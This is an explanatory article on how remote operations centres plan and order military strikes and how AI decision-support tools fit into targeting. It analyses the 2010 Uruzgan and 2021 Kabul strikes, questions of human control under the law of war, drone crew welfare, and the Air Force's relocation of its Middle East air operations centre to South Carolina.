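# Remote operations centres and AI in military command decisions

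## How strikes are planned and ordered from a distance

An operations centre is a headquarters that plans, orders and follows military operations. It may be a few kilometres behind the fighting or on another continent. Its staff collect reports about the enemy, choose what to attack, match each target to a weapon, send orders to the units that fire, and then try to find out what happened. Satellite links and drones let staff do much of this work very far from the war. Armed forces have also begun to give them software that finds possible targets in pictures and messages, ranks them and proposes a weapon for each.

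The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. One of the most detailed public descriptions is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for American commanders. Other armed forces divide the work differently, and a staff under pressure may not follow its manual, but the document gives a good idea of how many people work on a planned strike.

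### Who sits in the room

A commander sets the objectives, decides which targets come first and approves the list of targets, or delegates that approval to a subordinate. Intelligence analysts work out what the enemy has and where. Target developers, whom the Americans call targeteers, assemble the case for each target. Weapons planners calculate which munition would do the required damage and how many it would take. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may open fire. Other specialists contribute knowledge of weather, supplies, communications and the local population. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as work shared among these specialties.

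The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a lawyer immediately available to advise at every level of command, but the authority to strike stays with the commander. British headquarters also have a policy adviser. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, the lawyer considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him would be legal but would almost certainly end the talks.

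Senior staff and officers from the army, navy and air force meet in a targeting board. Under the American model agenda, they review the past 24 hours and look up to 72 hours ahead. They don't deal with the current day's strikes, because the people on the operations floor are responsible for those.

### A suspected rocket store, step by step

Suppose rockets keep landing on an airfield, and the staff come to suspect a warehouse at the edge of a nearby town. Trucks stop there at night. A row of houses stands eighty metres to the east, and a bakery backs onto the yard. The warehouse is fictional, but the six phases that follow come from the American manual.

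In the first phase, the commander states what the strikes are for, perhaps to stop the rocket fire for two weeks. The draft guidance includes direction from the president and the defence secretary and a general picture of the enemy. Strategists, planners and analysts work on it before the commander approves it. The guidance also sets the criteria for identifying a target and names who may approve one. Software can help by drafting, testing and ranking courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what, when and with which weapons. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, includes this among the tasks of the AI tools in the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and command software.

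In target development, the second phase, the warehouse either becomes a target or is dropped from consideration. Analysts gather satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, informants' reports and old database entries in an electronic folder. They try to work out how the enemy's whole rocket force operates, from workshop to truck to launch crew, and what would change if this one store disappeared. Even a perfect hit achieves little if the enemy keeps rockets in forty places or can refill the store within days.

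Targets then go through several checks. The commander may ask intelligence agencies outside the headquarters to vet a target that the staff could easily have misread, or one that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander can proceed despite an agency's doubts. A validation board then considers whether the target serves the objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

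Much of the new software is used in this phase to merge data from many sources and to spot, classify and track objects and people. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses an invented strike to show how this might happen and explains the technology involved. In the scenario, algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a message, which is translated by a large language model, an AI system trained on text. The analyst does not speak the dialect and has to trust the translation.

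A similar alert could flag the warehouse. But it would show the analyst only that traffic had changed, and flour deliveries to the bakery might look much the same in satellite images. Airwars wrote the story as a warning. Because the case is fictional, it can show where an error might occur but not how often such errors happen.

Ordinary databases also matter in planning strikes from a distance. In 2018 the American target database was continuously copied between hundreds of nodes, so staffs in different places worked from the same entry, including any mistakes in it.

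If the warehouse passes, weapons planners enter its size, shape and hardness, the angle and height of the weapon's approach, and the damage they want into a program that uses munitions data to calculate the probability of achieving that damage. If one bomb has a 70% chance of destroying the warehouse, two bombs that fail independently have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²), but the second bomb also doubles the amount of explosive that lands eighty metres from the houses.

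Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm to civilians. RUSI reports that AI tools now exist for this task too. In this case the estimate is uncertain because the rockets may themselves explode and nobody knows how many there are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision to rest on a numeric process alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the defence secretary or the president.

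By the fourth phase the warehouse is one line on a ranked list, which may hold more targets than the available forces can strike. The staff draw a cut line, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. The briefing condenses thick folders into short summaries, as it did before AI, so the commander, who has the most authority, sees the least of the raw evidence. Software that ranks targets and pairs them with aircraft adds another filter. The essay in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which the workflow narrows the options before any reach the commander.

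An order then goes to a unit, whose planners work out the details of the mission. They now have live data, such as video, radar and calls from nearby troops. Before anyone fires, the crew and the controllers have to positively identify the target and confirm that it is still at the location listed in the target folder and still worth striking. Image recognition can label trucks and people in the video. If people are queuing at a nearby bakery, or trucks emptied the targeted store the night before, someone has to notice and call off the strike.

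Combat assessment comes last. The staff estimate the damage, judge whether the weapon performed, look for harm to civilians and recommend whether to strike again. An overhead image taken the next morning can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. AI tools also assist with the assessment, and in 2018 approved assessment reports already updated the American databases automatically, so each cycle supplies data for the next.

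### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target, meaning that the staff chose, studied and approved it before the operation. American air planners prepare such strikes on a rolling schedule that extends at least 72 hours ahead. They usually work on at least five daily orders at once: one being assessed, one being carried out, and three at different stages of preparation.

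If a drone crew sees men loading rockets onto a truck behind a bakery, the truck is a dynamic target, meaning one that staff find or approve while the operation is under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual divides the process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Before the truck drives off, the staff must establish its position, keep it in view, check the law and any restrictions, choose a weapon and decide whether to strike. On paper, the general standards of diligence stay the same, though the Joint Chiefs concede that staff may know such targets in less detail before striking them. Where one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, finding and fixing can happen at almost the same time, and coordination and approval take much less time.

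Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target, and they may identify a building as a target only at the last minute. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targets with stationary ones and dynamic targets with moving ones. For on-call targets, the staff plan the strike in advance and then wait for the target to appear.

Claims about speed often ignore planning time and parallel work. The War on the Rocks essay divides 24 hours by the thousand strikes that many accounts report for that period in the 2026 US war on Iran, and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That would be the real time per decision only if a single team had made every decision that day, one after the other. Staff may have studied a deliberate target for weeks beforehand, and several teams can work in parallel. A high rate of strikes is therefore a good reason to ask how long each review took,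 but it can't be used to calculate that time.

### Distance and automation

Moving people away from the fighting and handing parts of the judgment to machines are separate developments. Under the 2018 manual, a commander can already ask organisations outside the theatre of war to build target folders, calculate the weapons needed and assess damage, which Americans call reachback. An analyst who does this work in Virginia is remote but may use nothing more advanced than a database.

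Weapons can be automated without being operated from a distance. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets in defence of manned bases and vehicles, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. The supervisors in such cases are in the base or vehicle under attack. The directive did not allow these systems to select people as targets.

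| | People make the judgments | Software makes part of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the fighting** | An artillery observer watches the warehouse through binoculars and calls in fire | A ship's air-defence system picks out and shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises |
| **Far from the fighting** | A drone crew in Nevada watches the truck on video and fires on a commander's approval | Staff in another country approve targets that software found and ranked |

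Distance keeps the staff out of danger and can give them quiet, colleagues and archives, but they know the target area only through sensors and radio. Automation affects which buildings they look at. Distance and automation can also reinforce each other. A remote operator depends on a link that an enemy can jam, which gives designers a reason to let the weapon continue without the operator. In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, if they lost the link, attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

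### What counts as human control

A human is in the loop if a person must approve each engagement before it happens, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person supervises it and can stop it. Under the American definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This definition explicitly includes weapons with a human on the loop.

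A decision-support system is software that presents information, options or recommendations to a person who formally decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put targeting automation as a whole in this category.

In the warehouse example, software flags the building, ranks it third and proposes two bombs at a certain hour. An aircraft takes off only after an officer reads the recommendation and clicks "approve". The software picked the target in the everyday sense, but the attack needed a further human act, so nothing here selected and engaged a target by itself. The software is also not a weapon, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the term "autonomous weapons" has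 no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms. Still, most definitions require the weapon to strike without human intervention, and the officer's approval counts as intervention.

This classification does not depend on whether the officer spent twenty minutes with the folder or two seconds with the cursor. In the Airwars story, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a machine-made risk score, skips part of it and confirms the score. The analyst is still formally in the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong machine advice or to miss what the machine did not flag, further weakens such a confirmation.

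The War on the Rocks essay goes further, arguing that earlier technologies almost always informed a human conclusion, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". This seems too strong when an officer can refuse the system's recommendation, but it becomes more accurate as the officer has less time and evidence for refusing. States also choose whether to require formal approval at all. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy contains no general human-in-the-loop requirement, although some officials cite one.

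### What the law requires people to know

Whatever the technology, an attacker has three duties under the law of war: distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. The main text setting out these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. This matters less because the rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook. These customary rules cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

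Distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, requires a force to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So somebody has to know what is in a warehouse at the hour of the strike, and a report that was correct last year is not enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, which becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave.

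The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The person deciding must estimate who will be in the houses and the bakery, what the bombs and rockets would do to them, and how much losing the store would weaken the enemy. Software can help with all three estimates, but the actual judgment is the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, and the treaty provides no common unit for making it.

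Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target (text reproduced by Queguiner in the *International Review of the Red Cross*). A roundtable paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) lists seven duties in the article, including taking constant care to spare civilians, verifying the target, taking precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warning civilians where circumstances permit. To comply, staff must know their alternatives, such as whether a smaller bomb would be enough or a different hour would be safer. A strike at three in the morning may avoid a bakery's customers but still endanger the bakers working there.

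Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that one fixed level of certainty is enough for any attack, partly because forces do not target that way in practice. If they are right, a software score cannot establish that a commander is sure enough to strike just by passing a set threshold. In the Airwars story, the threshold is seven out of ten, at which a man is classed as a member of the enemy force.

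Lawyers also disagree about whether a human must do the analysis. The phrase "those who plan or decide" suggests people. On another reading, Article 57 requires that the analysis be done, and a machine that did it well enough would satisfy the rule. The dispute is mostly theoretical for decision-support systems, because the officer who approves the attack has the duties and needs enough information to meet them.

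### Four questions for every case

Where the people sat shows what they could see for themselves and what reached them only through a sensor or a link.

People use the phrase "AI targeting" whether the machine produced a translated message, an alert, a ranked list or a recommended weapon.

To understand how a strike was ordered, it is necessary to know who made the decision, how much time they had and what information they saw. Saying that an officer was "in the loop" doesn't establish this, because the phrase covers both an officer with a full target folder and a day to read it and one with a score and twenty seconds.

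After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, according to the essay in War on the Rocks. If software had recommended the target, the reviewers would also have needed a record of what data it held at that moment and why it ranked this target above the others.

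## Drone crews in Nevada and the Uruzgan strike of 2010

The US Air Force flies its large armed drones mostly from bases in the United States, and two crews share each flight in an arrangement called remote split operations. A launch crew near the runway starts the aircraft and takes off over a direct radio link. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the launch crew then powers up the satellite terminal and hands control to a mission crew. The runway may be in the Middle East and the mission crew in Nevada. Hours later a crew at the runway lands the aircraft.

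According to *SLR*, an explainer from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the second crew is needed because of the satellite delay. Roughly one to two seconds pass between a pilot's command and the picture that shows its effect. The delay hardly matters when the aircraft is circling above a road, but when it is a few metres above a runway, the pilot would be correcting for a gust that had already moved it.

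In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the sociologist Alexander Holder sets out who does what in the control station. The pilot commands the crew, flies the aircraft and talks on the radio. The sensor operator points the cameras and does the targeting if the drone fires. A mission intelligence coordinator handles the written chat through which other units send information. When a strike looks likely, an off-duty pilot joins them as safety observer to advise on procedures and the rules of engagement.

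Another team, called screeners, watches the same video from elsewhere and types what it sees into the chat. In 2010 the screeners for the Uruzgan mission sat at Hurlburt Field in Florida, where the chief screener was a civilian contractor who outranked a junior Air Force officer on the team, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. The Maven programme later gave part of this kind of video monitoring to software. Holder cites an estimate that keeping one Predator or Reaper in the air for 24 hours takes 61 people near the war and 149 in the United States.

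### The convoy near Khod

Early on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team of twelve and about thirty Afghan soldiers and police landed by helicopter outside Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. They were looking for a Taliban explosives workshop. The village was almost deserted, and intercepted radio calls summoned fighters to attack the team. The crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead spotted vehicles driving towards Khod, and a Predator crew at Creech, more than 11,000 km away, turned its drone's camera on them too.

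Nobody used AI that night. Much of what happened is on record because freedom-of-information requests led to the release of the Army's investigation by Major General Timothy McHale, with over 2,000 pages of appendices, and a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the morning's events from these documents in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, and most of the times below come from his account.

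The gunship left at 05:34 because it was short of fuel. The team at Khod could not see the vehicles, so its commander, an Army captain, now depended on the Predator's reports, which he received through his joint terminal attack controller, the soldier who directs aircraft by radio. The captain also had the intercepted calls, and the Afghan troops with him said that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on.

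The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted. They were travelling together in the dark for safety on the road to Kandahar.

### How reports of children changed on the way

The screeners could not speak directly to the captain or his controller. They typed messages to the drone crew in Nevada, and the pilot decided what to say on the radio.

| Time | What the screeners in Florida reported | What the pilot told the controller at Khod |
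|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | A child helping men to load an SUV, then two children beside it | "Two possible children" in the SUV |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helping a child into the back of the SUV | Potential use of human shields |
| About 07:38 | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children | The same; then, asked about their age, "early teens" |
| Soon afterwards | One adolescent | One adolescent |

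After the first message, the sensor operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't written "possible child", then added "possible" himself. He later told McHale that the crew added the word to any call it was unsure of. A sergeant from the operations centre at Bagram maintained that everything had been "possible" before the strike, but none of the early chat messages the sergeant read into the record had that qualifier.

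The crew reported human shields after they thought they saw a scuffle in the back of a different vehicle, a pickup. Gregory can't tell whether they were reinterpreting the screeners' message about the child or describing something else. They radioed the report without asking the screeners in Florida.

They also didn't ask when the controller wanted to know whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) reproduces this part of the transcript, in which the camera operator suggests adolescents and the pilot settles on early teens. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By then the captain had been watching his perimeter for hours, and the children had become almost irrelevant to his picture of the convoy.

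Each change was small, and "possible" is a fair word for a shape on an infra-red screen. But the crew did not doubt their own suspicions in the same way. When they saw no rifles, they assumed the men had hidden them in their clothes or left them in the vehicles. They called a warm patch in a truck "all their guns". When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

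A military lawyer at Kandahar later drew the opposite conclusion from the same video, reasoning that if a screener could recognise a child in such blurred footage, the child must be quite young.

### The warnings that did not reach the captain

Shortly before 07:00, two jets passed overhead and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The drone crew and the controller wondered whether it was fleeing or "flanking" (going around to attack from the side). In Florida, the chief screener followed the vehicles on a digital map and saw them pass every road that would have led back to the soldiers. At about 07:10 she typed that they seemed to be evading the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The intelligence coordinator in Nevada replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the screener's view to anyone in Khod.

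The pilot told McHale's team that he had made "the most conservative call". One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing, but the pilot meant keeping the Americans on the ground safe. This helps explain why a crew in no danger itself leaned towards a strike.

The special operations centre at Kandahar had the Predator video on a giant screen. Its night battle captain, the officer who runs the operations floor, had been in the job for three weeks. The three more senior officers were asleep. He watched the video, acknowledged the reports from Khod, and saw no need to wake anyone or call a lawyer. Nobody made an entry in the log for two hours after 05:36.

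The day shift's battle captain saw that the convoy was moving away and fetched the lawyer. The lawyer arrived shortly after 08:00, asked how far the convoy was from Khod and was told 12.8 km. He advised that the officers did not have sufficient grounds for an airstrike because the video showed no hostile act or intent. The officers agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

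Pressure also came from Bagram, the next headquarters up. At 08:20 its commander, Colonel Gus Benton, telephoned Kandahar and made clear he wanted the convoy hit. He believed it was closing on the soldiers, but he had not looked at a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed the direction of travel. The officer who took his call did not treat it as a direct order.

The captain at Khod knew nothing of either conversation. He had meanwhile heard more intercepted calls. He had also heard reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. He thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. The artillery and air support officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours.

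Staff in Kandahar could not easily correct the captain. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries, so a message would have gone by chat to the drone crew in Nevada, who would have radioed the controller. The captain would then have had to turn on a satellite phone. He said he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to attack. McHale's team couldn't verify this because the reports it had from Khod stopped at 06:50. The day battle captain insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

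### The strike and the findings

At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters, cleared by the captain at Khod, destroyed all three vehicles. Their crews had no access to the drone's video and had flown out believing that the Special Forces team was in combat. The Predator had one missile left and was to go after anyone who ran, but it did not fire. The helicopters stopped when their crews noticed brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and word of civilian casualties took about twelve hours to go up the chain of command. The drone crew in Nevada first reported women after six minutes and children within 25, and searched the wreckage for weapons but found none.

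The death toll remains uncertain. Most early press reports gave 27. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put it at up to 23, with 12 injured, while Holder interprets the military's investigations as finding that up to 16 died. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 deaths.

McHale listed four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision to attack and badly defined terms. He praised the captain for waiting for hours but found that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The drone crew had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because soldiers had come to take it to mean "enemy". General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and American forces in Afghanistan,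 accepted this. He reprimanded four officers and admonished two of lower rank.

A second investigation, by the Air Force, looked only at the drone crew and concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's part. The Air Force had an interest in that finding, but Holder gives an independent reason to take it seriously. The published transcript contains everything the crew said and everything it heard over the radio. It includes the controller's words only when he was speaking to the aircraft, and nothing that the captain, the officers at Kandahar or the screeners said among themselves. Anyone who reads only the transcript will therefore tend to blame the crew.

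Just before the attack, the sensor operator said "Remember, Killchain!" to the intelligence coordinator. The safety observer explained to McHale that crews typed the phrase into the chat to keep irrelevant messages out during a strike. This was routine, though it also discouraged people outside the control station from interrupting. The journalist Andrew Cockburn instead took the remark as a reminder to concentrate on the task.

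Distance clearly made things worse. The crew and the screeners saw the convoy through a narrow, grainy picture from about 14,000 feet, and even the screeners, who came closest to the truth, reported no women. But errors did not consistently increase with distance. The chief screener in Florida read the convoy's route correctly, while Benton, in Afghanistan, did not. The Predator pilot said the gunship crew, which had been overhead, was the first to talk of tactical manoeuvring. The most obvious failure was that people who each held part of the information did not pass it on effectively. The one person with the authority to attack had neither the video nor the lawyer's advice, and he never heard the screener's warning.

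### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American strike cell followed a white car through the city and killed its driver, an aid worker named Zamarai Ahmadi, with a Hellfire missile fired from a drone. The strike also killed nine other civilians, seven of them children. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that the cell was in Qatar.

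The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law. At a briefing quoted in Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, he attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The cell expected an Islamic State bomber and read Ahmadi's errands as the actions of one. Ahmadi's employer, the charity Nutrition and Education International, asked in a statement published by the American Civil Liberties Union how anyone could follow a man for eight hours and not find out who he was.

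Some details closely resemble those of the Uruzgan strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the teams supporting the cell could add context only through a secure chat. The video showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before launch, but Said's investigators saw them only when they studied it carefully, without the pressure of the moment. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information-sharing within the cell and with its supporting teams, and a better check for civilians.

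Outsiders can verify far less of this. Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), but the team's report is classified, and there is no public transcript to check his account of who believed what. In December 2021 the Pentagon said that the two commanders who reviewed the report had recommended no accountability measures (Hadley, 2021, *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*).

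### Does distance make killing easier?

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a 2010 report on targeted killings that operators working far from the battlefield and entirely through screens might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. Critics can find ample support for this concern in the Uruzgan transcript. The sensor operator called the convoy a sweet target. As the vehicles forded a river, the pilot said he hoped the people in them would drown.

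The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones in *Moral Predators* (2010), arguing that if a strike is justified, a commander should not expose a soldier to danger that achieves nothing, and so should prefer the drone. Defenders also claim that a crew that cannot be shot has no need to hurry. The commander of the Air Force wing that flew Predators from Creech said "We own time" and boasted that his crews could make sure they had exactly the right target.

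The Uruzgan strike doesn't fit that claim well. The crew watched the convoy by drone for over three hours and became more certain as the morning went on, though they saw nothing that justified it. Extra time helps if someone uses it to test the first impression. At Kandahar, the lawyer and the day shift did that within an hour. The drone crew spent most of their time looking for the weapons they assumed were there.

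The case doesn't prove the critics right either. Soldiers in the field also talk callously about people they take for the enemy, and the captain who ordered the attack was in the same valley system as his enemies and afraid of encirclement. The pilot was trying to protect him. Distance removes a crew's fear for itself, as the defenders say, but a crew supporting troops on the ground still has those troops to fear for. Finding out whether remote crews fire too readily would require comparing many similar decisions by drone crews and by crews in cockpits, and armed forces don't publish the records needed to do that.

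Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014), surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. In a companion paper on 1,094 respondents, about 11% reported high levels of distress, and the most common complaints were understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. About half of those invited responded, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

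In *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records from 2003 to 2011 to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had a higher rate of new diagnoses and counselling cases, 25.0 per 1,000 person-years against 15.9. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems.

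Medical records miss people who avoid the doctor, which pilots have reason to do because a diagnosis can ground them. The comparison also leaves out sensor operators and screeners, who look at the pictures most closely. Still, the figures don't fit the idea that crews feel nothing or that the work damages most of them. They can't settle the moral argument, because a crew that fired too easily may still suffer afterwards.

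### How crewing has changed

The Air Force has since begun to do without the specialised launch crew. The Reaper, which replaced the Predator, can now take off and land on autopilot over a satellite link, although a human crew must still monitor the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In July 2023 a crew in the United States used this method to launch and recover a Reaper at an air base in Kuwait (Garden, 2023, *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover*). Maintenance staff can start the engine from a portable station and then pass control to the automatic system. By November 2024 crews at Creech were training to land by satellite. The autopilot does not choose targets, but it lets distant crews oversee takeoffs and landings, which signal delay had previously required a crew near the runway to fly.

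Drone crews can no longer always count on watching a target for hours before someone has to decide whether to strike. Predators could circle over Afghanistan that long because the Taliban had few weapons that could reach them. In the spring of 2025, however, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, the Associated Press reported.

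## Moving the Middle East air operations centre to South Carolina

The headquarters that scheduled flights over the Middle East was still within easy range of Iran's missiles long after drone crews had settled in Nevada. The Combined Air Operations Center ("combined" is the military word for working with allies) occupied a bunker-like building at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, 175 miles from Iran according to The War Zone's *Hardened Underground Facilities Now Being Sought For Al Udeid Air Base* (2026). From 2019 the US Air Force gradually shifted the centre's work to Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The move did not depend on AI. People still drew up plans and gave orders, but from much farther away.

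### What the centre does

The centre's main product is the air tasking order, a daily document listing which aircraft units must send where, when and for what mission. Colonel Frederick Coleman, who commanded the centre at the time of the first transfers, called this work resource management in a 2023 panel discussion, transcribed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watch, Read*. For example, fighters over Syria need tankers for refuelling, and a tanker over Syria can't also serve Afghanistan. Bill Torson, who works on the centre's software, told the same panel that much of the preparation time goes on emails and hundreds of phone calls, many asking how many planes a base has available.

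In 2019 Coleman's staff tried to hand some of this work to a subordinate command. They let the air command in Afghanistan plan its own flights, since it had its own fighters, drones, transports and tankers. This worked until the centre needed the tankers over Iraq and Syria. When the centre also took away a fighter squadron, it had to end the arrangement.

The centre also runs the current day's order. Officers on the operations floor follow aircraft in flight, direct air defence and redirect planes when a mission changes. The air commander holds authority over strikes on behalf of the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for all American forces in the region. Other headquarters choose targets too. In Afghanistan the airmen did their targeting for the American command there, so officers in Qatar could supply an aircraft for a strike without judging the target themselves.

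### From a one-day test to a second centre

On Saturday 28 September 2019, staff at Shaw ran air operations over Syria, Afghanistan, the Gulf and other areas from more than 7,000 miles away, while hundreds of seats in the Qatar centre were empty. Some 300 aircraft were in the air, Taylor (2019) reported in *U.S. Air Force shifts Mideast command center to South Carolina*. Qatar took back control after 24 hours. Many of the Shaw staff were reservists and members of the National Guard, according to the Air Force's own account, Vidal's *AFCENT executes command and control of AFCENT from Shaw AFB US*. The Air Force had re-formed the squadron that hosted them only ten days earlier.

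The War Zone (2019) objected that a single day, with the Qatar centre ready to resume, did not prove that Shaw could manage for long. The next transfer, in 2020, was a better test. Workers gutted and rebuilt the operations floor at Al Udeid for $3 million, and Shaw covered its functions for several weeks. Mullen's *USAFCENT upgrades CAOC while demonstrating distributed operations* reports that the staff at Shaw also took part in an air and missile defence exercise that October while handling the normal daily flights. However, the handover was planned, and neither base was under attack.

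In April 2021 the Air Force also moved the 727th Expeditionary Air Control Squadron, known as Kingpin, to Shaw in South Carolina from Al Dhafra Air Base in the United Arab Emirates, where it had spent ten years. Kingpin tracks what is flying across the region and reports it to the operations centre. It also helps manage the airspace and supports strikes. More than 150 Americans and allies went to Shaw, though the squadron kept a presence in the Gulf, according to *'Kingpin' command and control squadron moves out of UAE* (Mccurdy, 2021).

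In the early transfers, however, Shaw still relied on computers in Qatar. Coleman told the 2023 panel that air operations centres kept their data in their own basements, and that his staff at Shaw had reached Al Udeid's system through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that caused delays. A missile that wrecked the basement at Al Udeid might therefore have stopped work in South Carolina too, unless the Air Force had a usable backup elsewhere, which Coleman didn't mention.

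By 2023 the centre had moved its tasking order software to the cloud, so staff could reach it over a network without going through the basement in Qatar. Coleman had heard that staff once sent out the order from an apartment complex in Sumter, the town next to Shaw. The centre still had to move many of its other systems to the cloud.

### Why commanders wanted a second centre

Major General Chance Saltzman, then the deputy air commander, said in 2019 that the centre was too important to be a "single point of failure", a part whose loss stops the whole system. Coleman said Iran had signalled several times that it meant to attack American forces, according to Al Bawaba's *US Air Force Temporarily Shifts Command From Qatar to S. Carolina* (2019). Shortly before the test, drones and cruise missiles hit oil installations in Saudi Arabia. Such low-flying weapons are hard to spot in time.

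Commanders were also reluctant to depend on large permanent bases. Byron Pompa, the air command's operations director, said they "can't have a ton of permanent-fixture operating bases" in the region, as quoted in JNS's *Amid tensions with Iran, US Air Force relocates Mideast command center*. They could also lose a base for political reasons. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had been in a dispute with Qatar since 2017, and the Air Force had moved the centre out of Saudi Arabia in 2003 as the Saudis grew uneasy about hosting American forces.

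Central Command said after the test that it had no plans to leave Al Udeid in Qatar, according to Binnie's *AFCENT command moves from Qatar to US to increase resilience*. By 2024, the staff was split about equally between the two bases, with 300 to 400 people at each.

Keeping both centres cost money. Colonel Alan Docauer, who worked on the Air Force's plans for future centres, complained to the 2023 panel that budget officials mistook distributed work for a way to save money and cut posts, when its purpose was to survive an attack. He also worried about the "5,000 mile screwdriver", his phrase for distant headquarters adjusting details that people on the battlefield should decide. Good communications make this easier, and Docauer feared that after two decades of such control, airmen had forgotten how to act on their own.

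Working with allies from South Carolina is harder than issuing tasking orders from there. According to U.S. Central Command, in early 2026 officers from 17 nations had places in the Qatar centre, and the United States and its regional partners had just opened a cell there to coordinate air and missile defence. Some foreign liaison officers had moved to South Carolina. The others could in principle work through the network, but Torson called allied access "the tough one", because it needs changes in policy as well as in technology. Governments have to agree on what each officer may see before that officer can get an account.

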